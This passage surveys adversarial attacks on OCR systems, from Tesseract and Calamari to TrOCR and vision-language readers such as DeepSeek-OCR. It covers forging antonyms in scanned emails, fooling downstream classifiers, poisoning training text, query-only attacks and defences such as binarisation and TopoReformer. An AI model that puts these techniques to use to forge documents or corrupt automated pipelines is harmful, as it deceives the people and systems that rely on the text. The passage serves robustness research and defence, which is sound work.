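A digit classifier has only nine wrong answers, whereas Tesseract chooses from 110 characters, which can form about 146 million four-character strings. Most of these strings are useless to an attacker who wants a believable document. Song and Shmatikov note that small changes to an image typically make an OCR model return nonsense or reject the image. The CTC loss helps the attacker because it covers the whole string, so a step that damages a neighbouring letter increases the loss.

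Successful changes are also hard to reuse, because how Tesseract reads a letter depends on its neighbours. An alteration to "in" that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally". Even the same word needs new changes in a different document, so a forger can't keep a stock of altered letters to paste in where needed.

### Antonyms in 16 fonts

Song and Shmatikov took 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend", from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. They allowed up to two letter changes for words of up to five letters, three for words of six to nine letters and four for longer ones. They drew each word in four typefaces and four styles and attacked version 4.00 alpha of Tesseract. The table shows how often Tesseract returned the chosen antonym.

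| Typeface | Regular | Bold | Italic | Bold italic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 94.17% | 96.67% | 94.17% | 95.00% |
| Courier | 79.17% | 96.67% | 93.33% | 93.33% |
| Georgia | 91.67% | 94.17% | 95.00% | 92.50% |
| Times New Roman | 88.33% | 91.67% | 90.00% | 96.67% |

The range is 95 to 116 of the 120 words. Tesseract rejected at most one altered image per font, so in nearly all the failures it returned text other than the antonym.

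In regular Arial, SCAR changed 76% of its words into some other dictionary word, while this attack produced a specific target word 94% of the time. Access to the gradients and being able to use grey pixels probably both helped. The word lists and image sizes also differed, so the gap does not show how much either one helped.

Longer documents give the attacker more words to choose from. Song and Shmatikov searched 7,945 of Hillary Clinton's published emails and found words from their antonym list in 2,207 of them. In one email, they made Tesseract read a decision to increase US forces in Afghanistan as a decision to decrease them. In another, they made it read the date of a dinner as "Thursday, May 21" instead of "Tuesday, May 19". They had to change both the weekday and the date so that the two would still match.

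Not every antonym fits its sentence. Replacing "fired" with "hired" in a sentence about burning down a barn produces nonsense. Song and Shmatikov suggest that an attacker could use a language model to discard such replacements. Wrong dates, names and amounts are less of a problem because they can read as naturally as the right ones.

### Effects on software that reads the output

When OCR output goes straight into another program, the false text doesn't have to make sense. Song and Shmatikov showed this with two models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One used logistic regression on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and the other used a convolutional network on longer reviews from IMDB.

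They first worked out what text would fool the classifier. For each word in a review, their program tried every vocabulary word within two letter changes and kept the one that most lowered the score for the correct answer. It made these replacements, starting with the most effective, until the score was low enough. They then altered the image so that Tesseract would output the new text.

In one positive review, "fun" became "junk" and "the best of" became "too mess too", and the classifier's positive score fell from 0.91 to 0.07. A person reading the output would know something was wrong, but an automated system may not have anyone reading it.

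| | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Images that produced the intended text | 92% | 88.7% |
| Classifier's accuracy before the attack | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier's accuracy after the attack | 5% | 0% |

The accuracy before the attack is 100% because Song and Shmatikov used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly and was already known to mislabel after their word replacements. They chose 250 of these from each collection. On ordinary test reviews, the classifiers were right 78.4% and 90.1% of the time. The drops to 5% and 0% therefore show that altered images can make Tesseract output text that fools the classifier, almost exactly as the attacker intended, but they don't measure the chance of success on a review picked at random.

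Every attack on IMDB worked, even though 11.3% of the images did not produce exactly the intended text, so text close to the intended wording was often enough. The attacker had to change about 30% of the words in a Rotten Tomatoes review to push the score for the correct answer below 0.1, but only 1% to 2% of the words in an IMDB review to push it below 0.01.

The same method worked on a model that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics. The model assigned about 86% of 250 posts, turned into altered images, to the topic the attacker had chosen. Posts about religion were the hardest to move to another topic and needed changes to 13–34% of their words.

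An attacker could also damage a classifier during training if its developers collect the training texts by OCR. When Song and Shmatikov replaced some of the Rotten Tomatoes training reviews with false versions, the resulting model was less accurate. Tesseract returned the intended text for 91.3% of the 300 false reviews they made into images. But these reviews had 87% of their words changed on average, so a developer who looked at even a few would probably notice.

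### Printing, scanning and other OCR systems

All these attacks altered a digital file. Printing and scanning blur faint differences in shade, so an attack on paper needs stronger contrasts. Song and Shmatikov therefore optimised the image at several sizes at once and continued until the model was very confident in the false text. They then printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch. Tesseract read "superiority" in the scan as "inferiority".

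The L2 distance for this image was 14.3, about five times as large as for the digital attacks, and the noise was easy to see. Stronger noise also makes Tesseract more likely to reject an image. In a test on 500 words, the rejection rate rose with the L2 distance. Distance isn't the only factor, though, since Tesseract rejected an altered image of "implicitly" with a distance of only 2.34.

Song and Shmatikov show one successful printed example and say that some of their examples work, but they give no success rate, so the experiment shows that a printed attack is possible but not that it is reliable. At 72 dots per inch, each pixel covers about a third of a millimetre of paper. A sharper scan would give the recogniser a different image, and the attack might fail.

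The altered images also failed to fool other OCR systems. GOCR and the old version of Tesseract split a line into separate characters, so they process the image quite differently. OCRopus reads whole lines with a recurrent network, as the newer Tesseract does, but binarises them first. According to Song and Shmatikov, this destroys almost all of the attacker's changes. SCAR's flips would survive this step unchanged, but they might not fool OCRopus.

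### Hiding the changes in a watermark

Even faint grey noise can look suspicious on a white page, so Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, tried to disguise it as a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. They attacked a Chinese line recogniser trained with CTC, using 158 sentences from a newspaper. In each sentence, they tried to make the recogniser misread one character as another with a similar shape and the opposite meaning. No pixel could change by more than a fifth of the range from black to white.

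They compared several rules for where the changes could go. They also tested the altered images on Tesseract, which the attack had not been designed for. In the table, "target" means that the system returned the chosen text, and "any error" includes those cases plus all other misreadings.

| Where pixels could change | Target | Any error | Target, Tesseract | Any error, Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
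| Anywhere | 92.4% | 93.7% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Inside a watermark shape | 60.8% | 61.4% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Inside the shape, darkening only | 52.5% | 53.2% | 19.6% | 88.6% |
| Inside a grey watermark already on the page | 55.1% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| On the letters and along their edges | 87.3% | 88.0% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| Plain watermark, no attack | – | 37.9% | – | 17.1% |

The watermark was always in the centre of the image, so it often missed the character the attack needed to change. Changes limited to the letters and the area around them avoided this problem and worked almost as well as changes allowed anywhere in the image. This limit resembles SCAR's, and the altered text looks slightly bold or imperfectly printed. However, it allows faint changes to every pixel near a stroke, whereas SCAR fully flips a few pixels.

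Tesseract misread most of the altered images and returned the chosen text in up to a fifth of cases. That is more than Song and Shmatikov found when they tried their images on other systems. This may be partly because Chen and Xu picked pairs of similar characters, so almost any disturbance could push a recogniser towards the intended character.

Some of the changes also still worked after strong JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. At a quality setting of 20, target success on the Chinese recogniser fell from 92.4% to 38.6% for changes made anywhere in the image, and from 60.8% to 46.2% for changes made inside the watermark shape.

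Later the same year, *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) solved the problem of the fixed position. FAWA first runs an ordinary attack and finds the largest area this changes, which is normally the word to be altered. It puts a grey watermark over that area, then starts again and changes only pixels inside the watermark. The attack produced the chosen text every time against Calamari, an open-source line recogniser that read all the clean test images correctly.

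The attack even worked when the new word looked nothing like the old one, as when "tennis" became "amazon". Such replacements needed much larger changes. For single words in Arial, the mean squared change per pixel was 9.4 for an easy one-letter replacement and 44.6 for a whole new word, with pixel values running from 0 to 255.

Chen and colleagues report that, for changes to single letters, the watermark reduced the mean squared change by 60% on average and the number of steps by 78%. The 60% evidently leaves out the watermark itself. The watermark's grey differs from white by about 81 levels, so a watermark covering a tenth of an image would add about 660 to the mean squared change. The 60% is therefore the reduction in what the attacker has to add to a page that already has a watermark. The difference between the altered page and a clean copy would be much larger.

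The watermark alone lowered Calamari's accuracy on single words from 100% to between 53% and 77% in four of the fonts, and to 6.6% in Courier, which has thin strokes. The calculated changes add control over which wrong text Calamari outputs.

Removing a letter was easier than replacing or adding one. Chen and colleagues explain that the recogniser tends to treat a blurred letter as a CTC blank, which is dropped from the output. In Courier, 65% of the misreadings caused by the plain watermark were too short. This may partly explain why regular Courier had the lowest success rate in the antonym experiment, since an attack that accidentally removes a letter does not produce the target word.

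Chen and colleagues also moved the watermark about ten pixels to the right, so that it no longer touched the letter to be changed. The attack still reached its target for 83% of the words in Courier and 36% to 45% in the other fonts, but it needed about 18 times the mean squared change. A line recogniser can therefore misread a letter whose own pixels are unchanged, although those pixels still have the most influence on how it reads the letter.

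The method can also help OCR. When Chen and colleagues chose the correct text as the target, a few steps restored Calamari's accuracy on watermarked words to 100%. An office could use this to stamp pages "confidential" without making them harder for OCR to read.

### Few pixels or many on signs and photographs

Photographs of signs and shopfronts have busy backgrounds, which hide faint noise better than white paper does. *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) attacked five recognisers for such images. Three used CTC and two used attention, where the model produces one character at a time and takes the earlier ones into account. For the attention models, the attack raises the probability of each target character given the ones before it.

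The goal was to replace two characters in each word, and the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images for every recogniser and test collection. It usually took between 14 and 61 steps, far fewer than the 1,000 that Song and Shmatikov allowed. Like their attack, it could change many pixels slightly.

Success depended heavily on knowing the model. When Xu and colleagues tested images made for one recogniser on another, 6% to 33% of the attacks worked. Against Baidu's commercial OCR service, whose parameters they did not know, 21% to 27% worked.

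Xu, Dai and Cao (2021), in *Less Is Better*, try to change as few pixels as possible without knowing the model's parameters, using only its output probabilities. They alter very few pixels and rely on the recurrent layers to carry the effect along the word. The shifted watermark in the FAWA experiments shows that an effect can spread this way, but also that this can take much stronger changes than altering the letter directly.

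*The Best Protection is Attack* (2023) develops this approach to protect privacy by keeping software from reading text in photographs. The attack chooses the positions of a few pixels and their new values using differential evolution, a search that combines candidate solutions to make new ones and keeps those that work better. Limiting the choices to a fixed set of values reduces the number of queries. The attack had a much higher success rate against Baidu's service than earlier methods did.

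This attack is more like SCAR than the gradient attacks. It can change a pixel's shade a lot, so the change may survive binarisation but may also stand out as a speck.

Changing only a few pixels can also make it harder to hide a whole word. Li and colleagues point out that earlier searches tend to concentrate their changes in one part of the image, which leaves most of the characters readable. Their method sets a separate goal for each character and coordinates the searches, because a change aimed at one character can disturb the others.

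### A transformer that reads handwriting

TrOCR, the recogniser with an encoder and a decoder, generates text in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Beerens and Higham (2023) attacked it in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*. Beerens wrote "A robot may not injure a human being" by hand and scanned it. TrOCR read the original scan correctly, but read "not" as "now" after they altered the scan. They did not test whether the attack would work on paper.

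Their objective also combines squared L2 distance with a term that favours the chosen text. This term measures how far each target token's score is below the highest competing score, and becomes zero once every target token has the highest score. The attack then stops, whereas the CTC loss would keep decreasing as confidence increased.

Beerens and Higham tested the attack on 1,861 lines from IAM, a standard collection of English handwriting. In each line, they picked a token at random and tried to replace it with the one TrOCR ranked tenth most likely in that position. The rest of the line had to match the target text exactly. The attack succeeded on 25.7% of the lines, while two simpler gradient attacks succeeded on about 8.5%.

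This rate is far below those for Tesseract and Calamari, but it doesn't show that TrOCR is more robust. The tenth most likely token may look nothing like the original, whereas Song and Shmatikov chose words with similar spellings. The TrOCR attack also ran for at most 50 steps. A changed token can also affect everything the decoder outputs after it, so a single replacement is more likely to change the rest of the line.

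Untargeted attacks were much more effective. They raised the character error rate above 1, so correcting the output would take more edits than the true text has characters. This can happen when TrOCR adds long stretches of text that are not on the page. All the tests used the smallest TrOCR model, with 62 million parameters, which Beerens and Higham chose partly because earlier work suggested that smaller models are generally harder to attack.

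The changes were very faint. In successful targeted attacks, their L2 norm was about 0.3% of the image's L2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change is therefore at most about 0.003, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary image file. Rounding the pixel values when saving the image could therefore undo part of the attack.

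## Recognisers that return only text

Beerens and Higham needed TrOCR's parameters to calculate their changes. Many newer recognisers run on a company's servers and return only the finished text, so an attacker gets neither gradients nor confidence values. These recognisers are often vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and generate text. Some specialise in documents, but general-purpose models, such as the two Choi and colleagues tested on cheques, can also transcribe a page.

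### From image to tokens

A vision-language model processes both images and text as tokens. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, describe the steps for a document model of that name, which anyone can download:

1. The software scales the page to a fixed size, such as 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and pads any space left over.
2. It cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 squares, each of which becomes one token.
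3. A small convolutional network merges these into 256 vision tokens. Each is a list of numbers and represents 4,096 pixels on average.
4. A language model generates the text from the vision tokens, one text token at a time.

At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image x and the text so far. The probability of a whole text y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is the product of these:

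P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In these recognisers, each token depends on all the earlier ones, so one misread word can change the text that follows it. CTC, by contrast, treats the outputs at different positions as independent.

Wei and colleagues tested how few vision tokens a page needs. The model's precision was about 97% when a page had fewer than ten text tokens for each vision token, but fell to about 60% when it had 20.

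### Guessing from context

Some of this accuracy comes from the language model predicting which words are likely. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much by making the text less predictable. They rendered 112 English pages as clean images, then made versions with absurd words, swapped letters or random strings of letters. The table shows DeepSeek-OCR's average precision at three settings.

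| Text on the page | 64 vision tokens | 100 vision tokens | 256 vision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Some words replaced by absurd ones | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The model sometimes replaced text on the page with a different word, reading "ayreadl" as "already" and "Squeaker" as "Square". PP-OCRv5, which reads cropped lines, lost only 4.9 percentage points on random letters and reached 89.5%, so the letters were legible.

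Using the surrounding text to guess words could help or hinder an attacker. Suppose flipping a few pixels makes an image of the word "hail" favour "fail" by 3 to 1, but the rest of the sentence favours "hail" by 50 to 1. If the model treats these as independent evidence, it still favours "hail" by about 17 to 1. Invoice numbers and surnames lack this protection because the surrounding text rarely favours one reading over another. When the model guesses wrongly, it often outputs a real word, which makes the error harder to catch.

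### Small changes can shrink or grow

Scaling matters more for these models than for a recogniser that receives a small image directly. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 2,480 × 3,508 pixels. If the software shrinks it to a height of 1,024 pixels, each pixel the model receives covers about 12 pixels of the scan. If the software simply averages those 12, changing one from white to black darkens the resulting pixel by only about 22 of the 255 steps between white and black.

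DeepSeek-OCR can also cut large pages into tiles of 640 × 640 pixels and process them alongside the reduced page. With two tiles across and three down, each tile pixel covers about 3.5 pixels of the original page, so the same flip darkens it by about 72 steps. The attacker's change is weaker than on the original page but much stronger than on the reduced page.

A small image may have the opposite effect. Wei and colleagues' formula for how many vision tokens a padded image really uses depends only on the image's shape, which implies that the software enlarges small images to fit. A four-letter word from the Tesseract experiment, roughly 48 pixels wide with its margins, would grow about 21-fold. A single flipped pixel would then become a block larger than one of the 16 × 16 squares.

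The result of merging 4,096 tokens into 256 is harder to predict. The network that merges them has learned which details to keep, so it might discard a speck or pass on its full effect.

Saving the image can also erase faint changes. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025), which attacks two models that answer questions about documents, therefore requires the altered page to still work after the attacker saves and reloads it.

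### An attack that uses only the output text

Sun and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-OCR in August 2026 using nothing but the text it returned. To measure progress, they chose a similarity score for two strings a and b:

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings, and M is the total length of the matching blocks of text. For "hail" and "fail", the block "ail" matches, so ρ = 2 × 3/(4 + 4) = 0.75. Identical strings score 1. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the new output less similar to the original output, while in a targeted attack they try to make it more similar to a text they have chosen.

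The score ρ gives a weak signal on a long page. If one letter in 4,000 changes, ρ falls from 1 to 0.99975, and if the output stays the same, it does not change.

The attack then has to find out which way to change the pixels. SCAR tests pixels one at a time, which would take more than a million queries for every pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 image. Sun and colleagues instead change all the pixels at once, in a random direction u that makes some lighter and others darker. They submit the image with this change added and again with it subtracted, then compare the two outputs. For an image x, a step size h and q random directions, the estimated gradient of the loss L is

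ĝ = (1/q) × Σ [L(x + huᵢ) − L(x − huᵢ)]/(2h) × uᵢ

In an untargeted attack, L is the similarity to the original output. If adding a random pattern gives a similarity of 0.97 and subtracting it gives 0.99, the attack moves the image in the direction of the pattern. If both give 0.98, that direction contributes nothing.

Each round uses nine queries, eight for four random directions and one to check the updated image. The attack queries the original page once and runs for at most 20 rounds, so it uses at most 1 + 20 × 9 = 181 queries. The cheque attack needed an average of 10,372 queries for its high-confidence successes.

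The estimate gets worse as the image gets larger, although the number of queries stays the same. A colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, so four random directions typically capture only about 0.1% of the length of the true gradient. More directions would help, but even halving the shortfall would take more queries than an attacker could realistically make.

In the main setting, no colour value may change by more than 8 out of 255. Before each reading, the software rounds the values to whole levels and saves the image as a high-quality JPEG. Rounding and compression can erase the difference between the two test images, leaving the attacker with no signal. They can also push some values slightly beyond the limit of 8.

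### None of nine pages met the threshold

Sun and colleagues completed untargeted attacks on nine English pages from OmniDocBench, a collection of varied documents. They counted an attack as successful if the model returned some text whose similarity to the original output was 0.05 or less. None of the nine met this threshold.

With only nine pages, the true success rate could still be as high as about 28%, since an attack with that rate would fail on all of them about one time in 20. The threshold is also very strict, because at most 5% of the characters may match if the two outputs are equally long. An attack that garbled half the page would count as a failure, whereas in the Tesseract experiment changing one word was enough. The result therefore doesn't show that the model read all nine pages correctly, or that an attacker could not change a single amount.

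Targeted attacks failed too. The output did not change on the Chinese test pages. On a demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters but never contained the requested phrase.

The targeted threshold was even harder to reach, because the attack had to remove 95% of the initial difference between the output and the target text. If an attacker wants to replace four characters on a page of 1,000, the similarity to the target starts at 0.996. The difference of 0.004 then has to fall to 0.0002, which requires the output to match the target in all 1,000 characters.

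The attack had its most dramatic effect on another demonstration page, which Sun and colleagues left out of the count. The altered page looked much like the original, but the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The model repeated part of a sentence about children in a classroom again and again, then printed fragments of its own instructions.

The similarity fell to 0.0571, just short of success. Much of this fall came from the length of the output. Even if the new text had contained the whole original, the similarity would have been at most 2 × 7,775/(7,775 + 27,411) = 0.44. The actual score means that only about 1,000 characters matched.

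A runaway output like this could disrupt a scanning service, but it is easy to detect and of little use to a forger. It is also unclear how much the search contributed, because random noise of the same strength might have started the same loop. Sun and colleagues had not yet run their planned comparisons with random noise, blurring and JPEG compression, or measured how much the output varies across ten readings of the same clean page.

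These results don't give an L0 curve, which would show how the error rate depends on the number of pixels changed, because the attack can change every pixel on the page slightly. An attacker who flips pixels changes a few of them completely, and a model that resists one of these attacks could still fail under the other.

### Blur, snow and other ordinary damage

Other researchers have tested whether current models can cope with poor images, without searching for the most harmful change. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces OCR-Robust, a test with 812 questions about text in images. Of these, 482 cover material such as documents, receipts, signs and handwriting, and 330 cover charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

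They tested 18 systems on clean images and on five kinds of damage: two types of blur, a wavy distortion, shifted colours and artificial snow. Each kind had three strengths, making 15 conditions. They define worst-case retention as a system's lowest accuracy under any condition divided by its accuracy on clean images. A system that falls from 80% to 60% has a retention of 0.75.

| System | Documents and similar: clean accuracy | Worst-case retention | Charts, tables and diagrams: clean accuracy | Worst-case retention |
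|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 0.920 | 71.5% | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 0.799 | 71.8% | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 0.882 | 49.7% | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.624 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 0.753 | 26.4% | 0.805 |

Cheng and colleagues report that worst-case retention across all 18 systems averaged 0.826 for documents and similar images, and 0.676 for charts, tables and diagrams. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict robustness. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean accuracy on charts, tables and diagrams, but under its worst condition it answered about 49% of the questions correctly, compared with about 62% for Gemini 3 Flash.

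The last system in the table extracts the text with one model and gives only that text to GPT-5.1. This did worse than giving GPT-5.1 the image itself, even when the images were undamaged. The extracted text may leave out information needed to answer the questions, particularly for charts, where much of the meaning is in the positions of lines and bars.

"Worst case" here means the worst of 15 conditions that the researchers fixed in advance. An attacker who can flip k pixels can choose any k pixels and tailor them to each image, so worst-case retention does not set a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

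Cheng and colleagues tested salt-and-pepper noise, the condition closest to flipping pixels and the kind that Pointwise adds, only in a preliminary test with six models and 100 questions. It lowered accuracy by an average of 14% relative to clean images. They list noise rates of 1%, 2% and 3% of pixels, but the exact rates may have varied because they adjusted the strength in this test to produce set amounts of visible difference. In an image of a million pixels, even a 1% rate changes 10,000 pixels, selected at random rather than for their effect.

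### Text that people can read but models often can't

In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test, AdvSpot, from text that is hard for models for a different reason. Its 383 images cover 13 types, including mirrored writing, tiny letters, letters made of dots or symbols, and words hidden in AI-generated pictures. They started with tens of thousands of real images and kept only text that two annotators had transcribed identically, which is some evidence that people can read it. The models had to answer a question about a particular piece of text in each image.

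Gemini 3 Flash answered 45.2% correctly, the best result for an existing model. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.8% and GPT-5.1 scored 26.5%. Words hidden in AI-generated pictures were especially difficult, and no existing model in the main comparison scored above 17.1% on them.

Cao and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, called ArmorOCR, on artificial examples of such text. In the first stage, a "teacher" copy of the model received the correct answer and a version of the image with easier-to-read text, for instance one that had been shrunk or flipped. The "student" received only the original image and learned to match the teacher's output. A second stage rewarded the student for finding and reading text correctly.

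ArmorOCR scored 57.1% on AdvSpot, but the gains were uneven:

| Type of text | Qwen3-VL-8B | ArmorOCR |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in AI-generated pictures | 5.7% | 82.9% |
| Made of symbols | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Mirrored | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Tiny | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Low contrast | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| Stylised letters | 30.0% | 26.7% |

Each type has only about 30 images, so the small losses in the last three rows amount to one image each. The large gains are clearly real on this test, but they may not carry over to other images. On SmuggleBench, another collection of text that models tend to miss, ArmorOCR's average score rose only from 13.3% to 17.1%, and it scored 8.2% on AI-made illusions. These scores are far below the 82.9% above, though SmuggleBench uses a different measure.

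An earlier test, AdvOCR, has 100 questions, half about real images and half about artificial ones. To build it, Xu, Sun and colleagues (*VACoT*, 2025) started with 1,241 difficult images and removed those that both Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 read correctly. They also wrote the questions to provoke wrong or uncertain answers from GPT-5.

GPT-5 answered 17% of the questions correctly on the first attempt and 21% in at least one of five attempts. Its score is low partly because of how Xu and colleagues chose the questions, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 misreads text in general. The selection also makes comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro (15%) and Qwen3-VL-plus (24%) unfair to GPT-5, since they did not select questions against those models in this way.

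The paper's own small model, VACoT-3B, scored 55%. It can crop, resize, rotate, flip or denoise an image, or pick out its edges, before answering. It scored only 22% when told not to do this. The model could therefore read many of the images once it had a better view of the text.

Mirroring a word or building it from symbols can change thousands of pixels and doesn't require querying the model. Both tests show that models miss text people can read, but neither measures how many flipped pixels cause an error.

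### The missing few-pixel test

No published test appears to measure how many pixel flips a current vision-language model can withstand when reading text. The attack on formulas by Yoshida and colleagues comes closest. But they chose the pixels to fool pix2tex, and a search that queried ChatGPT itself might have found more harmful ones. They also changed at least 15 pixels in every attack, so the results don't show whether one or five would have been enough.

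Two studies have tested few-pixel attacks on vision-language models in tasks other than transcription. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) found that three of four image classification models were more vulnerable to changes in scattered pixels than in adjacent ones. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed only 1,532 pixels along two crossing lines, about 1% of the image, and lowered one model's accuracy on 300 photographs from 93% to 41%. Hu and colleagues fixed the position of the lines in advance, so an attack that could choose any pixels might need far fewer.

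The curves for Tesseract and MNIST therefore may not apply to newer recognisers. A model might withstand more flips than Tesseract did if it shrinks the page and uses the surrounding sentence, or fewer if it enlarges a small image or has no context.

An easy first test of a newer model would be to give it the 76 word images that fooled Tesseract. If it read them all correctly, this would show only that flips chosen for Tesseract do not transfer to the newer model. A fair test would search for new flips against the newer model itself.

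An attacker does not necessarily need confidence values. Pointwise adds noise and then removes as much of it as possible, and after each query it needs to know only whether the word is still misread, which the returned text can show. If the model sometimes gives different outputs for the same image, the attacker would have to repeat queries to tell a real effect from chance.

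## Defences and what they guarantee

Many OCR systems already have one defence, binarisation, usually for other reasons. Suppose an attacker darkens a light grey pixel from 200 to 150. The rule ⌊x/128⌋ gives 1 (white) for both values, so the recogniser receives the same image. If the attacker instead changes a pixel from 255 to 0, the rule gives 1 before the change and 0 (black) after it, so the pixel stays black and the change reaches the recogniser.

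Binarisation can also enlarge a change. For example, lightening a pixel from 120 to 128 turns it from black to white. Pixels this close to the threshold mostly lie on the edges of strokes, where they cover part ink and part paper. An attacker limited to faint changes can therefore still make some of the flips that SCAR makes.

### Binarisation on MNIST

Schott and colleagues measured both effects by comparing an ordinary convolutional network with one trained and tested on binarised digits. They included two other models: ABS, their own model with a separate network for each digit, and a network that other researchers had hardened against small changes of shade. The table's middle column shows the share of digits each model still read correctly when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.3 of the range from black to white. The last column gives the median number of pixels that Pointwise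 had to change.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Correct under small changes | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 9 |
| Network with binarised input | 98.5% | 64% | 11 |
| Network hardened against small changes | 98.8% | 88% | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 16.5 |
| ABS with binarised input | 99.0% | 77% | 22 |

Binarisation raised accuracy under small changes from 0% to 64%, but an attacker needed only two more pixels to cause an error. Small changes can still push pixels between about 0.2 and 0.8 past the cut-off of 0.5, so accuracy did not reach 100%. When Schott and colleagues limited the L2 distance instead, the network with binarised input did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Under that limit, an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change on a few pixels and push each past the cut-off.

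The figures of 16.5 and 22 for ABS come from the published version of the study, as quoted in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019). An earlier version of the study gave 22 and 36.

### Comparing the image with a typical digit

ABS resists attacks because of how it scores an image. For each digit, a separate network called a variational autoencoder learns to produce pictures of that digit from a short list of numbers. To read an image, ABS searches for the numbers that bring each network's picture as close as possible to the image. It then scores each digit by adding a penalty for unusual numbers to the remaining squared error, and picks the digit with the best score.

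A stray speck has little effect on this comparison. If the best "4" and the best "9" are both white at a pixel that an attacker blackens, the squared error rises by 1 for both digits, so the difference between them stays the same. Blackening a pixel where the loop of a "9" would close does change the difference. If that pixel has an ink value of 0.1 in the "4" picture and 0.9 in the "9" picture, adding ink raises the error for "4" from 0.01 to 0.81 and lowers the error for "9" from 0.81 to 0.01. The attacker has to concentrate on pixels like this one, which also matter to people. In practice, the best "4" and "9" can change too, because ABS searches again for each new image.

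Schott and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the change needed to fool ABS, but only in L2 distance, where it averages 0.69 over the test digits. Flipping one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in L2 distance, so for a typical digit the guarantee does not cover a single flip. The evidence that ABS resists flips comes entirely from failed attacks, and Sparse-RS later succeeded much more often than Pointwise had.

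ABS is also slow. It tries 8,000 starting points for each digit and then improves the best one in 50 steps. A version for small colour photographs reached only 54% accuracy. A recogniser like Tesseract's would need 110 such networks and a way to divide a line into characters.

### Removing specks

A cleaning step can undo some of the pixel flips. The simplest filter turns a black pixel white if all eight of its neighbours are white, and does the reverse for a white pixel surrounded by black. This removes most of the isolated specks that SimBA and Vanilla-SCAR leave on blank paper, and it takes almost no compute.

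SCAR's flips are harder to remove because they touch a stroke. A black pixel added to the side of a straight vertical stroke has three black neighbours, so this filter keeps it. A stronger filter gives each pixel the majority colour of the 3 × 3 square around it. The square around the added pixel has four black pixels out of nine, so the filter turns the pixel white again. But if the attacker adds two pixels, one above the other, the square around each has five black pixels and both additions survive. An attacker who knows about the filter may therefore need two flips instead of one.

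The majority filter also damages real text. In a stroke one pixel wide, each pixel has only two black neighbours, so the filter erases the whole stroke. A stroke two pixels wide survives but loses a pixel at each end. The type in the Tesseract experiment probably had strokes this thin. Even the gentler filter can delete a one-pixel decimal point, turning 12.50 into 1250.

Higher resolution helps because a filter can then remove marks that are small compared with a stroke. But the roughness SCAR adds is still hard to distinguish from the roughness left by worn type and poor printing. A filter strong enough to smooth every edge would also close narrow gaps, such as the one between the dot and the stem of an "i".

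### TopoReformer

Newer cleaning methods use a neural network to rebuild the image. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed specifically for OCR. It passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. A second network, the Reformer, adjusts the result to suit the recogniser. Both networks learn only from clean images, and the recogniser stays the same.

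The autoencoder's training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × topological loss.

The topological loss treats each image in a batch as a point. It records the distances at which groups of points join up or form loops, and penalises the autoencoder for changing these distances when it compresses the images. Kumar and colleagues argue that this preserves the strokes and loops that define a character. However, the loss measures how the images in a batch relate to one another, so it doesn't directly require the loop of a "9" to stay closed.

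They first attacked classifiers for MNIST digits and EMNIST letters with standard gradient attacks. Against the strong version of an attack by Carlini and Wagner, the full system raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, from 4.3% to 75.2% on digits and from 33.9% to 68.8% on letters. Two other attacks could change each pixel by at most 1% of the full range, about 2.5 grey levels. On digits, the undefended classifier still scored over 96% against these, so there was little to defend against. Binarisation would have erased nearly all such changes.

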